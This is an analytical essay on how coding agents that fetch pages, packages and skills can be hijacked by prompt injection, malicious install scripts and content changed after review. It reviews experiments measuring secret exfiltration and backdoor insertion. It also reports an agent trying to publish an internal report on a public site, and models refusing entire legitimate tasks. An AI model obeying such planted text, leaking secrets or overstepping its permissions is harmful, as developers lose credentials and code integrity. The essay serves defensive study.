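# Why it is dangerous for coding agents to reach malicious domains: data theft, malware and planted instructions

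## How coding agents fetch pages and install packages

A coding agent is a language model that completes software tasks by repeatedly using tools to read files, run commands and access the network. Developers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to fix bugs, add features and set up unfamiliar projects. This work relies heavily on material from other people, such as web documentation, source code in public repositories and ready-made components that a project needs to run. While fetching that material, an agent can reach a malicious domain, an internet address that serves content an attacker controls. The attacker may then be able to steal data, install malware or steer the rest of the session.

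A model only produces text, so it needs other software to fetch pages or install packages. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that passes the model text, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, summarizes an agent as a model, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request) and tools in a loop. *Harness Engineering* compares the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a core of roughly 100 lines and gives the model a single tool, a command shell, while Claude Code has 43 tools. The number of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can reach, because a shell can start any program on the machine, including programs that go online.

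### One task through the loop

Suppose a developer clones a project, copying its repository of source files from a host such as GitHub, and asks an agent to get it running. The harness assembles a prompt from the request, descriptions of the available tools, notes on the working directory and any instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, that the project's maintainers have left for agents. As *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains, the Codex harness then sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it returns a request, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop can include hundreds of tool calls before the model returns an answer.

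In Bolin's worked example, the first tool call prints the project's README, the introductory file in most repositories, and the README's text is then added to the prompt along with the user's request. All the text the model has at a given step is its context. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says this includes the conversation, file contents, command outputs and instruction files. UT Austin's course slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, explain that nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool, and that the tool's output is the model's next input.

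Coding agents rarely get a project running on the first install. *BootstrapAgent* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical agent that reads the README, the package metadata and the configuration of the automated tests, infers setup commands and runs them, then makes repairs and tries again when they fail. The files it starts from are often incomplete. For example, a README may explain how to use the software but not how to build it. The paper's own system took a median of 24.6 minutes per repository across 212 repositories, and a tenth of the runs took about 79 minutes or longer, which is a long time for a person to watch every command.

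The operator's instructions often send the agent to text that strangers wrote. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), the prompt for an agent that builds test environments instructs it to look for the project's contributing guide and README, install language and operating-system packages, and fix every error the tests produce.

### Where the agent goes online

Nearly every connection a coding agent makes to an outside machine begins with a domain name, such as github.com, which the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into the machine's numeric address. People and companies register domain names for a fixed term, and if they let a registration lapse, someone else can register the name.

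An agent setting up a project may first search the web for an error message, and the search engine returns addresses that neither the user nor the project's maintainers chose. It may then open a documentation page, which reveals information to the server hosting it. In *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026), coding tools fetched documentation from a given address, and the server logged the address requested, the complete request headers, the user-agent string and the visitor's IP address. The page comes back as text. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's page-fetching tool runs inside the harness and does not start arbitrary code, whereas a shell command that downloads something can also run what it has downloaded.

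Cloning a repository downloads everything its owners put there, from source code to instruction files. Installing packages means contacting a registry and sometimes other addresses listed in the packages. When the agent runs the project's tests, they may download a data file or call an online service at an address set in the project's code, even though the model asked only to run the tests.

*AgentBouncer* (2026), which presents a system for vetting agents' actions, explains that at the level of the operating system a network request appears only as a connection to a numeric address and port, usually with encrypted content. A package download can therefore look the same as the theft of a file. A monitor needs the domain name and the content of the request to tell them apart.

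### Why installing a package can run its author's code

A package registry is a public service, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, from which developers download software components by name. Most packages depend on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, so a single install command can bring in a lot of code from authors the developer has never heard of.

Some packages also carry install scripts. Bun is an alternative JavaScript package manager, and its documentation page *Lifecycle scripts* describes them as arbitrary shell commands that the package manager runs at set moments, such as just before or after installation. Packages with compiled parts use them to build or fetch the version that fits the machine. A malicious author can use them too, and the scripts ordinarily run with the permissions of whoever started the install. GitHub, which owns npm, called these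 scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026), because npm ran them for indirect dependencies too.

npm changed this in July 2026. Under version 12, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) sets out, dependencies' install scripts no longer run unless the user explicitly allows them. Nor does npm follow dependencies that point to a Git repository or a plain web address without permission. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) gives the reason for restricting Git dependencies: one could carry a settings file that overrode the Git program itself, so that its code ran even for users who had switched install scripts off.

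This reduces the risk considerably but does not remove it. Stéphane Robert points out in a July 2026 blog post that npm 12 blocks only the scripts of dependencies. The project's own scripts still run, and an agent may have just cloned that project from a stranger. Older versions of npm still run dependencies' scripts by default. Python's installer can also run a package's build code when it installs from source. In any language, a package's ordinary code runs once the project uses it. GitHub, in a review of a year of attacks on npm, explains that install scripts are appealing because an attacker using them doesn't have to wait for anyone to run the program.

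### What lies within reach

How much harm a bad package or page can do depends on what the agent can access, especially credentials, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens that prove a caller's identity to a service.

On a developer's own machine, the agent usually works with the developer's permissions. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any terminal command the user could, though the harness may ask for approval or block a command first. The same machine often holds login keys, cloud credentials and unrelated projects. A sandbox can reduce the agent's access by limiting which files, privileges and network addresses a program can use. But Barbaste and colleagues list no sandbox for four of their eleven harnesses (Aider, Pi, OpenCode and OpenClaw) and an optional one for Claude Code, while Codex and Gemini CLI have one built in. A sandbox can also leave many files readable. In May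 2026, Anthropic said that sandboxed shell commands could by default read the whole computer, apart from certain denied directories, and write to the working directory and its subdirectories.

A cloud container is an isolated environment on a provider's servers. It holds the project's code and any secrets the user has supplied, but not the developer's personal files. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes one way to store secrets so that a session can use them without exposing them to the agent. Network access varies by vendor and by phase. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* described setup scripts running with full internet access, followed by an agent phase with access off by default. Researchers sometimes put even less in the container. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), the agent has administrator rights and direct internet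 access but no credentials from the host machine, so an attacker who hijacked it could wreck the container but would find little worth stealing.

Automated build systems build and test a project whenever someone changes its code, and many also publish the finished package. They hold few personal files, but their credentials can be powerful. GitHub describes attackers stealing long-lived credentials from these systems and using them to spread malware through other projects.

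### Four ways an address can be dangerous

An attacker can register an address, often with a name that resembles a trusted one, but any name works if the attacker can get the agent to request it.

An attacker can also take over an address that used to be safe. GitHub reports that attacks on npm often start with phishing messages that trick a package's maintainers into giving up their accounts. The attacker can then publish a harmful version under a name that other developers already trust.

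Sometimes an attacker posts malicious content on a legitimate site. Anyone with an account can usually file a bug report on a public GitHub project. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks Codex to fix a reported bug, where the report includes a script that supposedly reproduces the bug but actually sends details of the project's latest change to the attacker's server. The agent reached the report through github.com, which is on OpenAI's preset list of domains for downloading dependencies.

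Finally, an attacker can claim an address that has no owner. Old documentation may still link to a domain whose registration has lapsed, and a model can make up a plausible package name that nobody has ever published. Once claimed, the name looks like any other malicious registration, but the attacker does not need to lure victims to it because requests for it were already coming in.

### Prompt injection

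Text from any of these addresses can do harm before any of the attacker's code runs. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the agent reads, and the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to screen job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve them for interview. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no direct access to the system and only writes something that the system later processes. For a coding agent, the hidden line could be in a web page, a README or a bug report.

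The title refers to an older attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by passing the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats it as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent safeguard. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process inherently separates instructions from data. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

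Vendors do label the text an agent reads. Bolin explains that each item in Codex's initial prompt has a role indicating how much weight it should carry: system text first, then developer, user and assistant text. Tool output is also labelled, and the model should use it for information without obeying it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated whether the model's internal activity reflects such labels. They trained classifiers on that activity while the model processed identical passages under different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The classifiers assigned injected text to the role it imitated rather than the role on its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

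The rise is a correlation, but it is in the direction the explanation predicts. It also suggests that David C's account is slightly too strong. The labels do have some effect inside the model, but wording that sounds like a user can outweigh them. Nor can an agent avoid the problem by ignoring everything its tools return, because the legitimate installation steps in a README also reach the model as tool output, and the agent has to follow them to do its job.

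## Why one outbound request can cause theft, infection or hijacking

Because a coding agent has to act on text from strangers, an attacker can harm its user without breaking into anything. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) ranks attackers by what they can do. The weakest can only post content, such as a bug report, a code comment or a web page. A more capable attacker can also publish tools for agents to use, and the most capable can interfere with network traffic, for example by making a domain name lead to the wrong machine. None of them can change the agent's system prompt, intercept its conversation with the user or reach the user's computer except through the agent.

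*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes similar assumptions about attacks through skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it seems relevant to a task. The attacker can publish skills, register package names on npm or PyPI, choose what a web address serves and change any of this later. But the attacker cannot alter the model or force anyone to install anything, so the attack cannot take effect until an agent fetches the page, package or skill.

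Maloyan and Namiot list five aims an attacker may have: stealing data, inserting harmful code into a project, gaining wider privileges, disrupting work, and keeping access for later. How far an attacker gets depends on the agent's tools. David C compares the agent to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. He suggests judging the possible damage by imagining that the attacker could use the agent's tools directly. On a developer's laptop, where the agent has a command shell, the attacker could do nearly everything the developer could.

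### The request can carry data out

An agent can leak private data through the address it requests. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how attackers trick the model into adding private data to the end of an address on their own server, then read it in the server's log. This is a form of exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone not entitled to it. The attacker gets the data even if the server returns an error or a blank page. The user may see nothing, since the agent can make the request in the background, for example to load an image.

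This makes outgoing traffic hard to restrict. OpenAI lets Codex users limit the agent to an allowlist of approved domains. In *Codex agent internet access*, Willison pointed out that the preset list had 71 package-management domains, any of which might offer a way to send data out, so he approved of OpenAI's further option to allow only requests that retrieve information. That option stops an agent from uploading a file in the body of a request, but the agent can still put a stolen key in the address of a retrieval request. Many legitimate sites also redirect visitors elsewhere, so a filter that checks only the first domain may let through a request that ends at the attacker's server.

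Data can leak even when the model cannot compose its own URLs. Willison describes a 2026 attack by Ayush Paul on the ordinary Claude chat product, whose page-fetching tool would open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and text that persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following those links. He recovered the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

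### The download can bring in code

Much of the code an agent downloads never enters the model's context, so the model can't evaluate it. This includes package install scripts and the scripts bundled with skills. Li and colleagues explain that the harness runs a skill's script and returns only the output to the model. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated the danger with a skill that supposedly made GIF images. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files, while returning harmless output to the agent.

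Training a model to resist planted instructions does not help much here, because the attack may not contain any. Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack in which Claude Code ran harmful code from a website. A reader pointed out that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the site, and Willison agreed.

When the attacker does need the model's cooperation, the request can look ordinary. Willison imagines a package with instructions to fetch data files using a helper program before running the tests. The helper is malicious and steals everything it can reach. Downloading data before a test is normal, so the instructions would not look wrong even to a careful model.

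### The page can bring in instructions

A web page can also do harm without containing a program, because the agent already has programs it can run. Text that persuades the model to run a command can have the same effect as malware, and a scanner that looks for executable code would miss it. The text also stays in the agent's context, where it can continue to influence later steps, and in that sense the attacker has hijacked the session.

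These sentences need not look like attacks. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective ones increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. OpenAI gives the example of an email about a company restructuring, which claimed that the reader's AI assistant had full authorization to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. OpenAI adds that most attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses.

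### How one leads to another

Attackers can combine these methods, using planted instructions to bring in code that steals data. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) studies an attack in which the attacker adds text to a coding rule file, an instruction file that developers share and reuse. When a task would normally call for a well-known package, the agent then writes code that imports the attacker's package instead. That package can steal data once someone runs the code.

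A malicious script can also plant instructions in its output, which the harness then adds to the context, or in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md. Li and colleagues warn that instructions planted in such a file would remain after the skill is removed.

A request usually identifies the software making it, which can help the attacker choose what to send back. Paul's site showed its planted text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the same address would have had trouble spotting the attack.

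### Testing the lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and is able to send information to the outside world. By untrusted content he means text or images that an attacker controls and that could reach the model. A single tool often meets the last two conditions, since a tool that fetches pages both reads hostile text and sends requests out. An agent with that tool on a machine that holds a developer's credentials meets all three.

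Removing any one of the three prevents the theft Willison describes. The table shows that other kinds of harm need fewer of them. Its last column excludes the connection that fetched the page or package.

| Harm | Private data | Hostile text in the context | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the agent send out a secret | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| A package's own code steals a secret | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
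| A package's own code encrypts or deletes files | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Planted text makes the agent add a backdoor to the project | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| The agent publishes a private file by mistake | Needed | Not needed | Needed |

The mistake in the last row nearly happened at Anthropic, with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt.

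Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledged that the trifecta "only covers the risk of data exfiltration" and praised a broader rule from Meta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) changes the third condition to the ability to "change state or communicate externally", so it also covers harms such as deleted files. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of the three properties in a session. It may therefore read hostile text and change state if it has no access to sensitive systems or private data. Meta argues that planted text would then have no meaningful impact.

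That seems too permissive for a coding agent, because other people will run the code it changes. A backdoor that is harmless in an empty container can do a great deal of harm once a developer merges it into a product. Meta's own example of a coding agent gives up a different property. Because that agent can change a company's production systems, Meta would filter what it reads by author. That could work inside one company, but an agent setting up a stranger's project has to read what the stranger wrote.

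### Content that changes after review

Users and marketplaces often review a skill before anyone installs it, to keep attackers out. This works only if the agent later reads the same content they reviewed. In June 2026 the security firm AIR built a skill whose files contained nothing malicious, only an instruction to read documentation at a web address AIR controlled. The maintainers of an open-source collection reviewed and accepted the skill, and AIR advertised it on Instagram. After people had installed it, AIR changed the content at that address.

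The Hacker News (2026) reports AIR's own estimate that the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The new instructions only collected users' email addresses. Every security scanner AIR tried had marked the skill as safe, which was correct for the files themselves. Li and colleagues call a skill of this kind "a pointer rather than a specification". Reviewers who check such a skill can't tell what its address will serve later.

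Packages can change in the same way. If a script names a package without specifying a version, an attacker can publish a malicious version after the script has been reviewed, and the next run will install it. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration of this by the security company SafeDep and note that no review could have caught it, because the malicious code did not yet exist. Script authors can easily prevent this by pinning their dependencies, which means recording the exact version of each one.

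A harness could store a fingerprint of a skill's files and ask for fresh approval whenever it changed. In AIR's experiment, though, the fingerprint would have stayed the same throughout, because it doesn't cover outside web pages that the skill relies on. The skills standard lacks even this protection. It attaches the user's approval to the skill's identity, so an edited skill keeps the approval given to the original. AIR also scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 of them, with 6.7 million installations in total, relied on outside instructions that might change. Most of these skills may be harmless today, but their users depend on whoever controls those addresses, and control may pass to someone else if a domain registration lapses.

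### Putting the risk together

For planted text to cause a theft, four things have to happen. The agent must reach the attacker's content, act on it, have access to something worth taking, and be able to send it out. The probability of theft is the product of the four, with each one estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

P(theft) = P(reach) × P(act) × P(something to take) × P(send)

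Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of an agent's fetches reach hostile content, that the agent acts on that content 20% of the time, that half of those sessions contain a valuable secret, and that nothing stops the agent from sending it. The risk of theft per fetch is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.1%. Because the factors are multiplied, a defender needn't perfect every one. If the agent can't reach any secrets, the risk of theft is zero, however often it acts on hostile content. Destructive attacks, such as deleting files, don't require a secret or a way to send it, so only the first two factors limit them.

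Even a 0.1% risk of theft per fetch adds up, because agents fetch a lot of pages and packages. If each fetch independently has a probability p of causing theft, the chance of at least one theft in n fetches is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 63%. The chance passes one half at 693 fetches, and an agent that keeps trying new sources when a request fails reaches that number sooner.

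Real fetches are not independent, though. One agent may visit the same few well-maintained sites hundreds of times at almost no risk, then open a single search result that is far more dangerous. Risks are also linked across users, because their agents share models and sources. Suppose 1,000 agents each fetch one page, with a 0.1% chance of theft per fetch. If their risks are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent suffers a theft, but usually only one or two do. If they all run the same model and fetch the same page, then in the extreme case there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 suffer a theft together, and otherwise none do. Both cases average one victim, but 1,000 thefts at once would be much more of a disaster.

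AIR's experiment came closer to the second case, since a change to one page could affect thousands of agents at once. Even agents that use different models may not have fully independent risks. Anthropic reports that some attacks tuned on its Claude Opus 4.7 also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although newer Claude models resisted nearly all of them.

### Are human developers any safer?

Coding agents share some of these risks with human developers, who also install packages with misspelled names, copy commands from forums and fall for phishing emails. Both use the same registries and run the same install scripts. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) acknowledges that agents inherit these older risks, including dependency confusion, in which an attacker gets an installer to fetch a public package in place of a company's private one of the same name.

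People are also not very good at checking what an agent does. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests, and only 143 (13.6%) stopped it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated check. Still, the results suggest that requiring a person's approval restores little of the care people might take when installing software themselves.

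Speed is one difference. An agent makes many tool calls, which raises n in the sum above, and often nobody is watching. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* also found that agents follow installation instructions in documentation without questioning package names, sources or versions. The outcome depends on the harness as well as the model. One setup caught an attack that went through in a different harness with the same model.

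A coding agent usually has no more privileges than the developer whose machine it runs on. But when an agent with the developer's keys reads a web page, the page's author has a chance to direct how the agent uses them, whereas the author gains no access to the keys when the developer reads the page. David C cites a simple remedy, which is to give a model only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing. Under that rule, a coding agent could read a stranger's README but could not use the developer's credentials while acting on it.

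Finally, a person usually knows whether a request came from their employer or from a web page, so a fraudster has to forge the source. A model receives both kinds of request in the same stream of text, with labels that it follows imperfectly. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Companies expect customers to deceive some workers, so they limit how much each one can give away. OpenAI also expects a sufficiently intelligent model to eventually resist such tricks better than a person can. That would make planted text less dangerous, but the model still could not judge package code that it never reads.

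## Experiments with planted instructions

Researchers measure how often agents act on hostile material by planting some themselves. They put an agent in an isolated environment with a fake secret, add hostile text or code to something the agent is likely to read or run, and give it an ordinary task. Then they check whether the agent leaks the secret or runs a stand-in for a harmful package. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the attack reaches its goal.

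Such tests fix two of the four factors in the formula for theft by putting hostile content in the agent's path and ensuring there is always data to steal. The rate therefore estimates how often the agent acts on the content and sends the data out under the test's conditions.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silent Egress* that early research mostly judged attacks by what the model wrote. Large public contests followed, in which people competed to make agents misbehave. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) describe a private benchmark that grew out of 1.8 million contest entries, was published in 2025 and is now widely used by AI companies. The agents in that contest are out of date. The newer tests below mostly check for effects outside the model, such as a request arriving at a server.

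### What the user asks for

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the attack the same and varied the user's request. They planted code in 20 popular open-source projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. The code would send a secret to a mock server standing in for the attacker's. It would work if the agent ran the file containing it before the model noticed it, so it did not need to persuade the model of anything.

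The researchers ran Codex 1,920 times with GPT-5.4, once for each combination of 20 projects, four tasks, four phrasings, three sets of extra instructions and two ways of laying out the planted code. They counted an attack as successful only if the secret reached the mock server. They also recorded whether the agent warned the user.

| Task | Secret reached the server | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
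| Run the project's tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and start the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The highest rate is about 5.3 times the lowest. (The paper gives the difference as 4.5-fold, which does not match its own figures.)

Part of this difference comes from where the researchers planted the code, which was in a configuration file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three. Comparing only those three is fairer, and the gap among them is still large. An agent that has to run every test will probably run the planted one, while an agent fixing a bug may run only the few tests that concern the bug.

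The task also seems to affect how the model interprets what it reads. In one pair of runs on axios, a popular JavaScript package, the agent installing the project spotted a suspicious install script and warned about it before running it. The agent running the tests took the planted file for an ordinary part of the test setup, and kept fixing and rerunning things until the secret had leaked.

The paper's figures on which files the agent opened support this, at least for the runs without extra instructions. Its percentages imply that the secret leaked in 37 of the 140 installation runs in which the agent opened the planted file (26%) and in 11 of the 22 in which it did not (50%), so reading the file may have helped prevent leaks. The pattern was reversed in the test-running task, where the secret leaked in 59 of the 115 runs in which the agent opened the file (51%) and in 12 of the 44 in which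 it did not (27%). An agent that gets far enough into a test suite to open its files is probably also more likely to run them. Having the hostile code in its context did not make the agent suspicious of it in either task.

The wording of the request had much less effect on leaks. Zhu and colleagues collected prompts that developers had posted on social media, grouped them by style and rewrote each task in three of the styles. The secret leaked in 25.8% of runs with a neutral request, 21.1% with a chatty, vague one, 20.5% with a very short one and 26.5% with one full of typing errors.

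Only the result for short requests differs significantly from the neutral one (p = 0.036), and that is weak evidence. The researchers made three such comparisons, and a standard correction for this would require p below about 0.017. They had also chosen the styles that differed most from the neutral one in a preliminary run on some of the same material.

The paper also gives two incompatible explanations for the result. In one place it suggests that a short request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and discover the planted code. Elsewhere it argues that the agent does less. The second explanation fits the data better, because warnings did not increase with short requests and the share of tasks completed fell from 62.3% to 54.7%. In one project, the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the test with the planted code. The agent finished the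 task without leaking the secret in nearly the same share of runs for both request styles (40.5% and 42.5%), so developers have little reason to shorten their requests to improve safety.

### What a warning tells you

A run without a leak can mean that the agent recognized the attack or that it never ran the planted file. Recording whether the agent warned the user helps to tell these apart. The agent gave a warning in only 1.3% of the bug-fixing runs, so although bug fixing looks like the safest task in the table, most of that safety probably came from luck. The same agent might well leak the secret if the bug involved the planted test.

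Warnings are harder to measure than requests to a server. Zhu and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, read each transcript and decide whether the agent had explicitly flagged the planted material, warned the user or refused to continue. They compared its verdicts with human labels on 192 transcripts. GPT-4o wrongly counted three warnings and missed three real ones, so its total of 20 matched the human count. The overall rates are therefore fairly trustworthy, though individual verdicts may be wrong.

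An agent can warn the user about an attack without preventing it. When the researchers added security rules to a set of ordinary skills, such as not running unverified code, warnings rose from 10.1% to 14.8% of runs. The leak rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, and it had been 22.6% with no extra instructions. They attribute this to the agent often raising the alarm during or after the harmful step. A late warning still lets the user cancel the stolen credentials, but to prevent the theft, the harness would have to stop the run before the code executes.

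A model that refuses a task may not be reacting to the planted instructions. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 real planted attacks from GitHub on five models, once each, with simulated tools. Some models blocked attacks by refusing the whole task, including the legitimate part. In several cases the model still refused after the researchers had removed the hidden text, so something in the visible content must have triggered the refusal. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed the user's task and pointed out the planted text in 12 of its 43 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 24. A benchmark that counts only successful attacks would score this the same as refusing the whole task, although a developer would find it far more useful.

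### Where the planted text sits

*Silent Egress* has one of the highest published success rates for attacks through web pages. The attack worked in 423 of 480 runs, or 88.1%, though the paper's abstract gives the rate as about 0.89 and it is usually reported as 89%. Lan and colleagues asked a simple assistant built on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, to summarize a page. They planted instructions in the page's metadata (its title or short description) in half the runs, and in the body or the text of a link in the other half. The metadata runs succeeded 209 times out of 240, or 87%, so the placement made little difference. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the assistant never contacted the attacker's server.

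In 95% of the successful attacks, the secret appeared only in the network request and the assistant's final answer looked normal, so the user would usually have seen nothing wrong.

We can learn little from this about current coding agents, though. The secret was already in the model's context, and the system prompt did little more than explain how to call tools. Lan and colleagues describe the set-up as deliberately favorable to the attacker. They argue that more capable models might do worse because they follow instructions more faithfully, but did not test any.

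Zhao and colleagues did test stronger models on web pages, with very different results. They ran OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can also write code, on a real virtual machine with live test accounts for email and chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet. In 50 cases, the agent fetched a tutorial-style page that contained planted instructions. GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 never carried out the instructions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 10 cases.

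Across all 169 cases, which also covered email, local documents, group chats and code repositories, success rates ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same model could be safe in one place and helpless in another:

- **Group chats:** all 15 attacks succeeded against all five models.
- **Links to a repository or package:** all four attacks succeeded against four models, and two of the four against Claude Opus 4.6.
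- **Local documents:** the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 50% for GLM-5.
- **Email:** the rate ranged from 2% to 20%.

The harness at least partly caused the group-chat result. OpenClaw labelled web pages and files as tool output, but it labelled messages from anyone in the group as user text. A stranger's message was therefore mislabelled and looked to the model like a request from its owner. Ye and colleagues found that even correct labels protect a model only partly.

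Instruction files carry a similar authority. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* tested its altered rule files with harmless lookalikes of well-known Python packages, hosted on a local copy of the package registry. In the main test, the open-source agent OpenHands worked on short programming tasks with each of five open models. On average, it wrote code that imported the lookalike in 79.3% of tasks, and in 67.7% the code also ran and triggered the lookalike's test message.

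Both figures leave out tasks on which the agent would not have used the genuine package correctly. The agent imported the lookalike much less often on larger jobs, in only 18.6% of 43 tasks that required reorganizing code across the files of an existing project. The researchers suggest this was because the planted text made up a smaller part of what the model was reading. If so, tests on short tasks overstate the risk in large projects, where developers often use these agents.

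### How hard the attacker tries

An automated search produced the text that achieved 79.3%. The search repeatedly rewrote the planted instruction and kept the versions that worked best on a practice agent. A hand-written instruction achieved 15.0% on the same agents and tasks. Testing only the hand-written instruction could have made the agents seem fairly safe.

In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect. They built a system that plants disguised code in a project, tries it on the target agent and uses each failure to revise the next attempt. The goal was to send planted secrets to a mailbox the researchers controlled while the agent did ordinary development work. On one agent, DeepSeek's harness with the V4-Flash model, the full method succeeded for 76.5% of projects, compared with 2.9% for a single attempt at a random location.

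They then tested the full method on four agents:

| Agent and model | Projects from which secrets arrived |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's harness, V4-Flash | 26 of 34 (76%) |
| OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 14 of 34 (41%) |

Altogether, the researchers obtained secrets from 74 of 132 projects (56%). They also destroyed files in 55% of projects and added a backdoor in 96%. A backdoor needs no outside connection during the task, so the agent probably has less to notice.

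These percentages count compromised projects, not successful attempts. The system could try up to 12 versions on each project, and one success was enough to count it as compromised. If each try had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 12 tries would be 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. The researchers actually needed 1,072 trials to steal secrets from 74 projects, or roughly one project for every 14 or 15 trials.

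Counting this way is reasonable if the attacker can rehearse. Anyone can install a popular coding agent, practice attacks on it in private and publish only the version that worked. But a developer who opens a poisoned project could have a lower than 56% chance of losing secrets if the attacker never practiced, or a higher chance if the attacker published only what had worked.

Real attackers do not seem to try this hard yet. Of the 43 attacks that *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* collected, 19 tried to steal secrets, and GPT-5.6 Luna followed four of them. The stronger models in the test resisted by refusing or by pointing out the attack. These results are encouraging for the planted text found so far, but they are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve with the methods in *Trojan Horse*.

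### The model and the harness

Models are hard to compare when each attack was tuned against a different agent, so Yang and colleagues replayed their 384 successful poisoned projects on other combinations of model and harness. They conclude that the model matters more than the harness. Changing only the model moved the average attack success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing only the harness moved it by at most 9.1 points. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most resistant of the four main models in every harness, with attack success rates of around 28% to 29%, compared with 57% to 65% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

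That conclusion may be too broad, because all four harnesses were given the same tool protocol, which removed some of the differences between them. Tests with unmodified harnesses found larger differences. In *Beyond the Payload*, GPT-5.4 leaked the secret in 22.6% of runs in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. In the study of altered rule files, Qwen3-Coder-30B imported a lookalike of the numerical package NumPy in about 16% of tasks in OpenCode and 95% in Aider.

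A low leak rate doesn't always mean a safer agent. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 leaked the secret in only 6.6% of runs without extra instructions, the lowest rate among the four combinations they compared. But it completed none of the 610 tasks, according to their records. Either the agent was failing to do the work, which gave it fewer chances to run the planted code, or the measure of completion was broken. One sign of a broken measure is that the paper gives two different completion rates, 36.8% and 64.3%, for the same set of Codex runs. I would not rank these agents on this evidence.

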